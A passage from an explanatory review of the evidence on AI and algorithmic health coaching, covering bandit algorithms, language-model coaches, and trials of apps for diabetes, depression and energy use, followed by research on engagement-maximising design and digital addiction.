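The usual analysis also assumes that one person's messages do not affect another person's behaviour. Wolf and colleagues note that this assumption can fail even in a micro-randomised trial. If the office worker gets a suggestion and takes along a colleague who is also in the trial, the colleague's steps count as walking without a message, and the suggestions seem less effective than they are.

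### What a language model adds and what it loses

A bandit can only choose from options its designers have prepared and use data they have turned into numbers. A language model relaxes both limits. Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bloom* that earlier coaching systems mostly personalised with quantities such as step counts, but much of what determines whether a plan suits someone, such as their reasons for exercising or the time they have, is easier to put into words.

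Their app, Bloom, starts with a chatbot coach asking about such things. The software uses the answers in weekly plans, notifications and progress summaries. If the office worker told the coach that she collects her son at five on Tuesdays, the app could plan around that, even though its designers had not included a field for school runs. She could also ask for changes to the plan in her own words, and the coach could refer to earlier conversations.

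A system's memory can be quite basic. In the trial that Hofer and colleagues describe, one version of the language model received up to five of its own earlier messages to the same person, so that it could be consistent without repeating itself. People interviewed cared a good deal whether a reply reflected what they had written. One had sometimes written a whole paragraph and got back only a request to enter the number of minutes walked.

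Without a bandit, the system mainly loses controlled exploration. In the same trial, the language model choosing without a bandit picked reminders of the benefits of exercise 60 to 70 percent of the time, although it had four techniques to choose from. The bandits spread their choices more evenly because Thompson sampling keeps trying options whose value is uncertain. Hofer and colleagues suggest that giving the model its own history reinforced its early choices.

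The language model's frequent use of reminders of benefits may have been a good choice, since people rated these messages highest. But the raw ratings exaggerate their advantage, because many of them were written by the language model, whose writing people preferred anyway. On average, reminders of benefits were rated 0.81 points higher than warnings about inactivity, but the gap shrinks to 0.53 in a statistical model that accounts for how the software produced each message. When one system both picks the technique and writes the text, it is hard to tell whether people liked the technique or the writing, and hard to identify the occasional person who responds better to a warning.

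With a language model, developers also lose the ability to check every message beforehand. Psychologists wrote the templates in this trial, and anyone could read them all in a minute. Jörke and colleagues had four experts try to provoke bad answers from their coach, and they built a set of 600 test examples for its safety filters. Such tests can find common failures, but the office worker may still write something unlike any of the examples.

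The third loss is repeatability, because the same request to a language model can produce a different text each time. *Generator-Mediated Bandits* (Brooks, Durham and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects learning. Its software picks a request, such as "write an encouraging message", but cannot control the text the language model returns. If the text is stern and the office worker stays at her desk, an ordinary bandit records that encouragement failed.

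Brooks and colleagues instead convert each text into a short list of numbers that describe it, and their algorithm learns how those numbers relate to the person's response, so it can treat the stern message as stern. Developers can also generate many texts in advance, without sending any to users, to find out what each request tends to produce. In simulations, this method learned faster than standard bandits. It works less well if the numbers leave out something that matters to the reader, such as whether the message is funny.

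A system can also use a bandit to choose the technique and a language model to word the message. One version in the trial did this, which preserved some exploration without lowering the ratings.

### Little data about people who change

All these methods have to learn from very few observations of each person. A coaching system that tested four messages at five times of day, on workdays and at weekends, would have 40 combinations to compare. Even if it sent a message at all five times every day for ninety days, it would try each combination an average of only about 11 times. This is why Hofer and colleagues limited their bandits to four of the 93 techniques in the standard list.

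Developers can partly make up for having little data on a new user by pooling data from others. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) describes some recent systems that share information across patients while keeping separate estimates for each. A new user then gets sensible suggestions from the first day, but the estimates for an unusual user start too close to the average and take time to adjust.

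With so little data, it can also be hard to tell whether a system has learned anything. Ghosh and colleagues examined the records of 63 HeartSteps users. For 18 of them, the software seemed to have found a clear pattern, nearly always that suggestions helped in almost every situation. The researchers then re-ran the algorithm 500 times for each user in a simulation where suggestions made no difference. A pattern that clear rarely appeared by chance for 13 of the 18, but chance remained a plausible explanation for the other five.

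Users' impressions don't help much in judging whether a system has adapted to them. Scott (2024), in *Designing Novel Approaches to Personalise Behaviour Change in Intelligent Systems*, tested learning algorithms whose users reacted well in terms of motivation and engagement, although the algorithms showed no significant evidence of learning because of problems with the implementation.

People also get used to messages (habituation). A basic bandit assumes that today's message has no effect on tomorrow's situation. Suppose a suggestion adds 100 steps in the next half hour but annoys the office worker so much that she takes 5 fewer steps after each of the next thirty decisions, a net loss of 50 steps. The bandit records the gain of 100 but doesn't attribute the later losses to the suggestion, because they occur whether or not it sends anything at those later decisions, so it keeps sending.

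Liao and colleagues warn that, for this reason, an algorithm that maximises only the immediate reward may send too many messages. The threshold in their formula is meant to prevent this. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* notes that recently deployed systems generally rely on such hand-made corrections and have no explicit model of how a person changes over time. These corrections depend on the designers guessing correctly what wears people out.

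Even a reward that accounts for fatigue can miss the long-term outcome. A prompt might get a smoker through the next hour without changing whether she smokes six months later. Wolf and colleagues write that much of the research on micro-randomised trials has focused on outcomes measured soon after each decision, although later ones are often more relevant to health. An algorithm can give future rewards more weight, but there is little evidence on how much more to give them.

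A system could instead optimise directly for the long-term outcome, but the office worker's 450 decisions lead to only one blood pressure reading, so it is hard to work out which decisions affected it. Suppose researchers have run a ten-day trial in which a coin toss decided, six times a day, whether to send a prompt, and they want to predict the result of sending prompts 60 percent of the time. They can give more weight to participants who got more prompts, multiplying a participant's weight by 1.2 (0.6 divided by 0.5) for each prompt sent and by 0.8 for each one withheld. After sixty decisions, someone who got 36 prompts counts about 130 times as much as someone who got 24, so a few people can dominate the result.

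Wolf and colleagues reduce this instability by blending the plan they want to evaluate with what the trial did, especially at the early decisions. The estimate becomes steadier but describes a slightly different programme from the one they set out to evaluate.

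## What trials show about AI coaching and personalised guidance

Trials of AI coaching have mostly found modest benefits over short periods. People walked a little more, used less electricity or felt less depressed, usually compared with people who had little or no support. One year-long trial found that an automated diabetes prevention programme did about as well as human coaches. There is much less evidence that fitting guidance to each user works better than giving everyone good advice.

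The results depend heavily on what the researchers measured. A pedometer or electricity meter records what people did, while a questionnaire records their opinion of an app or what they intended to do. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which conversations with a chatbot strengthened people's intentions. The gain had disappeared 45 days later, and no version of the chatbot led more people to report that they had acted.

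### Text messages before language models

The first HeartSteps study, *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, enrolled 44 adults for six weeks. Up to five times a day, the software randomly sent a suggestion to walk, a suggestion to interrupt sitting, or no message. A suggestion to walk added an average of 59 steps in the next half hour, a 24 percent increase that amounts to a little over half a minute of walking. The gain was 271 steps at the start of the study, more than doubling the number people would otherwise have taken, but it shrank over the six weeks. Suggestions to interrupt sitting had no detectable effect on steps, although people could follow them by standing up and stretching, which takes few steps.

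Two walking suggestions a day would therefore give the office worker about 120 extra steps. The effect is small, but the estimate is fairly trustworthy because a sensor counted the steps and the messages went out at random times.

*Daily Motivational Text Messages to Promote Physical Activity*, a study of students, found a similar decline. Motivational messages increased walking by 717 steps, but the increase was not statistically significant and weakened over time. Messages with feedback about steps did not help. Habituation is a plausible explanation for the decline in both studies, and it is a reason to distrust any trial that stops after two weeks.

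Unlike these two studies, *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a system does better when it learns from its users. The 24-week trial, called DIAMANTE, was for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. The control group got a weekly message asking about their mood. A second group also got daily messages that software picked at random, typically one about the previous day's steps and one to motivate them. For the third, adaptive group, a contextual bandit algorithm picked messages from the same collection and chose the time of day to send them, using each person's later step counts to improve its choices.

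The researchers fitted a straight line to each group's daily steps over the 168 days. The adaptive group's count rose by 19 percent, and they conclude that the learning algorithm made the messages more effective. The starting and finishing points of those lines make the result look less impressive:

| Group | Steps a day at the start | Increase | Steps a day at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive messages | 3,197 | 606 | 3,803 |
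| Random messages | 3,698 | 59 | 3,757 |
| Weekly mood question | 3,480 | 136 | 3,616 |

The adaptive group improved most, but it ended only 46 steps a day ahead of the group with random messages because it had started 500 behind. On the first day the gap was even wider, when the adaptive group averaged 2,277 steps and the random group 3,471. A group that starts low by chance tends to rise without any help. The statistical model also allowed each person a different starting level but assumed that everyone in a group followed the same trend, which can make a difference between trends look more certain than it is.

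The algorithm changed the number of messages as well as their content. The daily random group got no feedback message on about a fifth of days and no motivational message on about a quarter, compared with 6 and 9 percent of days in the daily adaptive group. The adaptive group therefore got about 1.85 messages a day and the random group 1.56. Some of the benefit may have come from sending more messages, which would not require any learning.

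### A year with an automated diabetes coach

People with prediabetes have blood sugar that is raised but below the threshold for type 2 diabetes. In the United States, doctors can refer them to the Diabetes Prevention Program, a year of group coaching on diet and exercise. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) reports a 58 percent reduction in diabetes among people who complete a human-led programme. Many people never start, often because the sessions clash with other commitments.

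Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, randomly referred 368 adults either to remote classes with a human coach or to Sweetch, an app that people could use at any hour without a human coach. Sweetch is paired with a connected bathroom scale and draws on data such as location, movement and calendar entries. A learning algorithm adapts its notifications to how the user behaves.

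The researchers counted participants as successful if they stayed below the diabetes threshold and met at least one of three targets after a year. The targets were losing 5 percent of their weight, losing 4 percent and exercising for 150 minutes a week, or lowering their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, by 0.2 percentage points. The success rate was 31.7 percent in the app group and 31.9 percent in the human-led group.

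This was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether the app was at most slightly worse than the human programme. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a shortfall of up to 15 percentage points, which is generous when only about 32 percent of people succeed with a human coach. The app met that margin, and the results made a shortfall of more than 8.2 points unlikely. They are still compatible with a success rate of about 24 percent for the app and 32 percent for human coaches.

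Neither the app group nor the human-led group did better on every target. According to the review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, 16.9 percent of the app group and 20.0 percent of the human-led group lost at least 5 percent of their weight. The app group exercised more, with a median of 210 minutes a week compared with 174. In each group, 26.9 percent met the blood sugar target. The trial was not designed to test these differences individually.

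A more serious problem is that everyone in the trial had a programme, so it cannot show how many people would have succeeded without one. Some probably would have. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes a six-month trial of Alive-PD, an older automated programme that set weekly goals and sent tailored emails. HbA1c fell by an average of 0.26 points among its users and 0.18 points among people receiving only usual care. The fall under usual care was almost the 0.2 points that counted as success in the Sweetch trial. Alive-PD had further benefits, including a larger fall in fasting blood sugar (7.4 against 2.2 milligrams per decilitre), but much of the change in HbA1c occurred without it.

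The app's clearest advantage was that more people started. After referral, 93.4 percent began the automated programme and 82.7 percent began the human-led one, with completion rates of 63.9 and 50.3 percent respectively. Despite the additional starters, the app's success rate was no higher than the human-led programme's. But an app that matches human coaches could reach many people who have no coach available, and that may matter more than a small difference in success rates.

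People don't necessarily enjoy AI coaching as much as human coaching. EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching* reports that, in later research, patients in the programme still valued contact with other people. It mentions social accountability as an area where future systems might improve. The office worker may find it easier to ignore a notification than a coach who will ask her on Thursday how the week went.

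### Chatbots for depression and anxiety

Chatbots for mental health also predate large language models. Many use cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. A review of 14 studies, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, found consistent short-term reductions in depression symptoms but mixed results for anxiety. In the first randomised trial, college students used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks. Their depression scores fell about 0.44 standard deviations more than those of students who received only information, but anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

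Therabot was the first therapy chatbot based on generative AI to go through a clinical trial. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025) used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot, which prompted them daily for four weeks, and the others went on a waiting list.

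Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among users of the chatbot Therabot who had depression. This figure exaggerates the chatbot's effect because it compares people with their own earlier scores. People often volunteer for treatment when they feel at their worst, and some would have recovered in a month anyway. The trial corrected for this by comparing users with people on a waiting list, and the users improved more. But a waiting list is a weak comparison, since people on it know they are not getting help and have nothing new to do. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* calls for larger trials in which the comparison group gets an active treatment.

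In a small trial reported in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to one of three groups for three weeks. The first group used ChatMind, an app that leads people through structured sessions of solution-focused therapy, in which users look for a small step that would improve their situation. The second talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for at least ten minutes. The third did neither.

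Both chatbot groups improved more than the third group on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. The effect was 0.47 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on a second depression scale or on measures of anxiety and well-being. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure.

ChatMind's therapeutic design may still have a benefit that the trial missed, because the researchers had planned the trial to detect only very large effects. They also lost more people from the ChatMind group. But the result makes it harder to attribute Therabot's success to its specialised training, since an untrained chatbot may produce some of the same benefit. A diary might too, because both chatbot groups had nine appointments to think about their problems and the third group had none.

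### Language models and measured behaviour

The strongest evidence that a language model's advice can change measured behaviour comes from a trial in student dormitories in Beijing. Li and colleagues enrolled 233 students, at most one per room, and sent them weekly messages for five weeks. One group got a link to a text report on their electricity and hot water use, and another saw the same report as an image in the chat. The third group got the image plus advice that a language model wrote for each student, based on their recent consumption, a personal profile and their comments on earlier messages. The advice described a specific change, such as a slightly shorter shower, and what it might save in a month.

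The students with personal advice used 32.4 percent less electricity than before the trial, compared with 14.1 percent less for those with the text report and 16.0 percent less for those with the image. Students with personal advice cut their hot water use by 14.1 percent and those with the image by 11.5 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In absolute terms, the language model's personal advice saved about as much electricity as Opower's printed home energy reports. The advice saved 0.56 kilowatt-hours a day more per dormitory room than the text report did, while Opower's 2 percent saving comes to 0.6 kilowatt-hours a day for a household that uses 30. The advice saved a much larger percentage because a dormitory room uses only about 3 kilowatt-hours a day.

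The students typed in their own meter readings, so they could have made mistakes or understated their use. Li and colleagues found few inconsistencies in the data, and a student who reported too low a reading one day would seem to use more the next. They also left 64 students out of the electricity analysis, mostly because they had too many missing or implausible daily entries. The result held when they allowed for the possibility that different kinds of students had dropped out of each group.

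Bloom, the Stanford coaching app, had a less encouraging result on measured behaviour. Jörke and colleagues gave 26 people the full app and 28 people a version that had no language model but kept the weekly plans, reminders and a picture of a garden that grew as users completed their activities. Across both groups, participants walked on average 1,680 more steps a day during the four weeks than in the three months before. The share who got the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 31 to 74 percent with the language model and from 41 to 71 percent without it.

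Some of that improvement may have had causes other than the app. The study ran in May and June, so the earlier months included colder weather. Participants also earned between $126 and $250 and knew that researchers were collecting their data. Comparing the two versions of the app avoids these problems, and it provides no evidence that the language model increased walking. The group that had the model gained 692 fewer steps a day than the other group, though with so few people, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,500 fewer steps to 150 more.

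The group with the language model did change its beliefs more. On a five-point scale, their agreement that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points, compared with 0.8 in the other group. The language model group also spent 5.6 times as long in the app. Jörke and colleagues suggest that such beliefs help people stay active in the long run. This is plausible, but a four-week study cannot test it. Participants in both groups mostly credited the plans, the garden and the notifications for keeping them on track, and few named the conversations as the most useful part.

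### Does personalisation add anything?

A coach can help people for reasons other than personalisation. In the dormitory trial, students in the third group got advice that was both specific and personal, while the others got only a report. The difference in electricity use could have come from tailoring the advice to each student or from telling students what to do. Separating the two effects would have required a fourth group that got sensible tips written for the average student.

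An older trial, *Web-Based, Computer-Tailored, Pedometer-Based Physical Activity Advice*, compared tailored advice with standard advice. Average steps across the two groups rose from 9,237 to 11,876 a day, with no significant difference between the groups. The trial had complete step data for only a small number of people, so it could have missed a modest benefit from tailoring. The results suggest that a pedometer and standard advice can increase daily steps substantially.

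Sweetch users also gave much of the credit to the app's simplest features. Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026), in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, surveyed people from the app group at the end of the year. Respondents most often named weight tracking, activity tracking and the bathroom scale as helpful for reaching their goals. All three are forms of self-monitoring that work without a learning algorithm. But people may not notice when a notification is well timed, so respondents probably undervalued the adaptive part of the app.

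Most other studies of personalisation have relied on ratings. In the four-week messaging study by Hofer and colleagues, participants preferred a language model's messages to fixed templates, whether or not a bandit algorithm had chosen the template. But every version of the language model could use what the participant had written that day. The study didn't include equally fluent generic messages, so the ratings can't separate the effect of personal relevance from that of good writing.

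The ratings also depended on what people believed about the system. At the end of the study, nine participants ranked ten messages they had received, then ranked the same messages again after learning how the software had produced each one. Templates chosen by the bandit moved up by an average of 0.6 places, and messages from the basic language model moved down by the same amount. One participant explained that she would have more trust in a system that learns than in "just normal AI".

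Giving an AI coach information about someone's personality seems to do little to improve any single message. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026) asked 90 people to recall five situations from the past week and rate messages that an AI coach might have sent them. A language model wrote the messages with or without information about traits such as openness and conscientiousness. This information did not detectably improve the ratings of individual messages.

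People who saw a larger share of personality-based messages gave higher ratings overall, and the researchers suggest that a consistent personal style may build rapport over time. The study is weak evidence for this because the researchers did not randomly assign how many such messages each person saw. The model decided for each situation whether to send a message, so people who saw different shares may also have described different situations. Participants also read all the messages in an online study, which gave them little time to build rapport.

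More ambitiously, a language model can build an entire app for one person. Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Interventions*, asked 300 people to choose a goal: walking more, eating better or spending less time on screens. One group got a standard tracking app. For the other four, the model wrote each person a new app during the session. In two of these groups, it also used people's answers about what motivated and interested them, and in two, people could ask for up to three changes. One inventive app, meant to reduce screen time, took the form of a late-night radio request line.

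None of this produced a detectable advantage over the standard app on the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance, including satisfaction and intention to change. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or larger, so smaller benefits remain possible. Intentions also had little room to rise, since people had already rated theirs at 5.6 out of 7 before seeing any app.

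Ahmed and colleagues emphasise in their abstract that the personalised version ranked highest on every self-reported outcome. In exploratory comparisons with the generated app that used no personal answers, people felt more strongly that the personalised app was their own (an effect of 0.42) and that they had chosen freely (0.36). The researchers ran many such comparisons and advise readers to treat them as descriptive. Nobody used the apps after the session, so the experiment measured how people felt about a new app, not whether it changed their habits.

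Letting people revise their app had no detectable benefit, and those who made more changes were less satisfied. Dissatisfaction probably caused some of the revisions. The software may also have made revising frustrating. It rebuilt the whole app after each request without access to the current version or earlier requests, so a second change could undo the first. Software that preserved earlier changes might produce a different result.

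These experiments suggest that people like messages that respond to what they have said, and that they can feel a personalised app belongs to them. It is still unproven whether personalisation makes them walk more or save more energy than good generic guidance would. Small studies cannot settle this, because generic guidance already has a small effect and personalisation may add only a fraction of that.

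### How long the benefits last, and for whom

Most of these trials ended within six weeks. That matters because effects can fade, as they did in HeartSteps, though fading is not inevitable. In the dormitory trial, the advantage of personal advice over the text report averaged 8 percentage points in the first week and 18 over the first two weeks, then stayed near 18 as Li and colleagues added later weeks to the average. These averages imply an advantage of about 28 points in the second week alone and about 18 in the remaining three, so the effect fell from an early peak and then seems to have levelled off.

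There is very little evidence on what happens after the coaching stops. The Therabot trial measured symptoms at eight weeks, a month after the daily prompts ended. Li and colleagues surveyed students three months after the last message and found little sign of relapse, but they relied on students' reports of their own behaviour. The diabetes trial lasted longest, but its final measurements came at the end of the programme. A coach that people must keep using can still be worthwhile, as a daily medicine can, but buyers would want to know whether a product needs continued use or teaches a habit.

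Many participants also leave, or stop supplying data, before a trial is over:

| Trial | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| DIAMANTE (Aguilera and colleagues) | 195 recruited | 168 analysed |
| Sweetch (Mathioudakis and colleagues) | 183 referred to the app | 117 completed the programme |
| ChatMind (Kuta and colleagues) | 44 assigned to the app | 17 completed all nine sessions |
| Dormitory electricity (Li and colleagues) | 233 enrolled | 169 analysed |
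| Bandit and language-model messages (Hofer and colleagues) | 93 enrolled | 28 answered the final questionnaire |

How these losses affect a result depends on whom the analysis counts. Mathioudakis and colleagues counted everyone they had referred, including people who never opened the app, so their success rate is what a doctor might expect after a referral. Aguilera and colleagues required at least 28 days of step data, so their result applies to people who kept the app running. Even people who stay may use a programme lightly. In Lalani and colleagues' analysis, Sweetch users opened the app on a median of 98 days out of about 330.

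People who build a product often help to test it. Dartmouth researchers ran the trial of Dartmouth's own chatbot, and the teams behind Bloom and the dormitory messages also evaluated their own systems. Kuta and colleagues recruited some participants through a well-being app owned by ChatMind's parent company. This is normal for early research and doesn't make the results wrong, but developers make many small decisions about comparisons and outcomes, and they have reasons to hope for a good result. The diabetes trial was better protected from developers' influence. Public agencies funded it, and although Sweetch's maker was paid for its services, it did not analyse the data or see the overall results. The company could still update the app during the trial, so people who joined late may have used a somewhat different product.

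The participants also tend to be people who are easy to help. Bloom was open only to people who had worn an Apple Watch regularly for three months and were at least considering more exercise. The messaging study drew mainly on university students and staff, with an average age of about 22. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. In the diabetes trial, participants could not take metformin or the newer weight-loss drugs (GLP-1 agonists), so the results may not carry over to the growing number of patients who take these drugs. Of the Sweetch users Lalani and colleagues analysed, 65 percent had at least a bachelor's degree and 2 percent were Hispanic.

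DIAMANTE is the main exception. A quarter of its participants preferred Spanish, and more than a third came from San Francisco's public clinics, whose patients are mostly on Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people with low incomes. The clinic patients who got adaptive messages increased their daily steps by about 31 percent over the trial, compared with 12 percent for people recruited online. The adaptive group improved significantly faster than the other two groups only among the clinic patients. Only 63 clinic patients took part, split across the three groups, so the finding needs to be tested in a larger trial. If it holds, studies of students and smartwatch owners may underestimate what these systems can do for people who have had the least help.

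## Engagement as a measure of benefit

Researchers judge a digital coach by its users' steps, symptoms or energy use. Companies more often judge it by engagement, and their argument is reasonable. People have plenty of other things to do, so they presumably use what they value. If so, a product that people use more must be giving them more. Economists call this idea, that people's choices show what they want, revealed preference. Software can also measure use cheaply and for every user.

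The claim about measurement is the best supported, although someone still has to decide what counts as use. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). These included lingering on a post for at least two minutes and replying to it, which produced the same signal whether the reply was angry or grateful.

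It is risky to assume that people use what they value, because they also do things on impulse and regret them. Even someone who values a product may not benefit more from using it more.

### How use can triple while benefit falls

Suppose the office worker spends ten minutes a day in a video app. Each minute is worth 3 units to her, and whatever else she would have done with it is worth 1. Her net benefit is 10 × (3 − 1) = 20. The company then adds features that keep her there for thirty minutes, and the average minute is now worth only 1.2. Her net benefit falls to 30 × (1.2 − 1) = 6.

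Her use has tripled and her benefit has fallen by 70 percent. She still benefits overall, so she has no reason to delete the app. The total value of what she watches has risen from 30 to 36, but she spent twenty more minutes to get those 6 extra units.

A user may stay on a platform for longer than is worth it to her. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares her to a party guest who has absent-mindedly emptied a bowl of potato chips. A host who goes by the guest's behaviour will refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping that he takes it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

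Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's judgement as what the user actually wants. This is her endorsed preference, meaning what she would choose for herself on reflection, as distinct from what she does on impulse. She views items one after another. Each has an average value *v* while she is still interested, and costs her *W* in time. After each item, she remains interested with probability *q*. There is also a probability *p* that impulse carries her straight to the next item before she considers leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's moreishness. On average:

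$$\text{items viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{net benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both formulas, the first term covers the items she wants to see. The second covers those she views after she has had enough, which cost her time and give her nothing. If the expected net benefit is negative, her reflective self doesn't open the app at all. With *v* = 3 and *W* = 1, the model gives these results:

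| Content | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.91 | 20 | 10 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

If sessions double from 10 items to 20, a company cannot tell from their length whether the user's benefit has doubled from 20 to 40 or halved to 10. If the company keeps making the content more moreish, sessions keep getting longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

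The company in this model wants to make its users happy and goes wrong only because it treats their behaviour as a record of what they want. Moreishness is not always bad. If the more moreish items are also better, session length and benefit rise together up to a point, after which sessions keep getting longer but benefit falls.

### Techniques that raise use

Designers have several well-known ways to get people to start or prolong a session. The research behind them varies a good deal in quality.

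Variable rewards are the most famous example. In laboratory experiments, an animal that gets food after an unpredictable number of lever presses keeps pressing persistently. *Citizens Versus the Internet* describes likes, messages and matches as such rewards, because they arrive at irregular intervals and prompt people to keep refreshing. It adds that Jonathan Badeen, a co-founder of the dating app Tinder, has acknowledged that this kind of research inspired the app's algorithms.

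Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether likes work as rewards, using more than a million posts by about 4,000 people. People posted again sooner when their recent posts had earned more likes. For about 70 percent of the Instagram users, a model in which people learn from likes explained the timing of posts better than one in which each person posts at a steady rate. In an experiment with 176 people, the researchers varied the likes and confirmed that they affected posting. This is good evidence that likes work as rewards, but because the study concerns the number of likes, it provides little evidence on whether their unpredictability has an effect of its own. It also concerns posting, while most of the worry is about scrolling. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* points out that there is no direct evidence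 that recommendation algorithms reward people on a variable-ratio schedule, meaning after an unpredictable number of actions, as slot machines do.

Streaks rely on people's reluctance to spoil a record. Across seven studies in *On or Off Track*, Silverman and Barasch (2023) found that people were more likely to continue a behaviour when an app's log highlighted an unbroken streak than when it highlighted a broken one. The difference was larger when people blamed themselves for the break, and smaller when they could repair the streak. Part of the effect may therefore be discouragement after a break, which could leave someone who misses one walk because of flu worse off. The benefit also depends on whether the streak counts daily walks or daily log-ins, because a log-in streak only gives the office worker a reason to open the app.

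With autoplay, viewers don't have to decide to keep watching. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) followed 76 Netflix users, half of whom turned autoplay off for at least ten days. UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay* reports that turning it off reduced viewing time. The lead author, Brennan Schaffner, argues that a five-second countdown is hardly long enough for viewers to recall why they opened Netflix. Yet before the experiment, 95 percent of the participants had felt in control of how long they watched, and 84 percent thought they watched a reasonable amount. People can therefore be content with how much they watch and still watch less when they have to press a button to continue.

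Endless scrolling does the same for a feed by loading new posts before the user reaches the end. According to *Can't Stop* (2026), it encourages unintentional, habitual use that people often regret. Some people interviewed in *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) lost track of time and noticed only afterwards. Others knew they were overrunning and carried on, including one who said, "I had that awareness, but I didn't do anything about it." Kleinberg and colleagues' impulsive self behaves in much the same way.

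Notifications start sessions instead of prolonging them. They can work well at first and then lose their effect, as HeartSteps' suggestions did, so a company that wants people to open its app has a reason to keep changing its notifications.

### The gap between use and endorsement

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, tried to measure how much of their app use people would rather do without. In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their Android phones that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, they paid a random group $2.50 for each hour its members cut from this time. The group reduced its use by 39 percent, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, its members still spent 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that habit sustains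 some ordinary use.

The researchers also gave a random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. The tool was optional, but 89 percent used it, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. It is hard to explain through revealed preference why people would pay to limit their use of free apps.

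From these results, the economists estimated that people would use social media 31 percent less, a reduction of 48 minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. The estimate depends on their economic model. The effect also varied widely between people. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The participants were volunteers, and short-video feeds were much less common in 2020, so the figure could be quite different today.

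*Digital Addiction* (2022) also reports that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. This makes users less likely to protect themselves by leaving. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self predicts how a visit will go and stays away if it won't be worthwhile. Someone who expects to spend five minutes but spends forty can keep returning even when the visits aren't worthwhile.

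People's opinions of individual posts also differ from what engagement implies. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected the first ten posts that the site's algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more posts like each one. They rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent posts overall, and its political choices 0.18 lower. Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

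The posts the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the most recent posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. The most recent posts came from accounts the users had chosen to follow, so their choice of whom to follow cannot explain the difference. Users still slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, so engagement seems to be a weak guide to what people want to see in general, though a misleading one for political posts.

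Another way to test whether using a product benefits people is to take it away. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) report experiments in which people deactivated Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 American election, while control groups did so for one week. The trials recruited nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users, according to Northeastern University. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, the six-week Facebook group improved by 0.060 standard deviations more than the controls, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The figure for Instagram was 0.041, which Reason (2025) notes was not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

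These effects are tiny, and the weeks before an election may be an unusually good time to leave. People also use social media for things that a mood index doesn't measure, such as news and invitations. Still, if the hours people spent there had been making them much happier, leaving should have made them feel worse.

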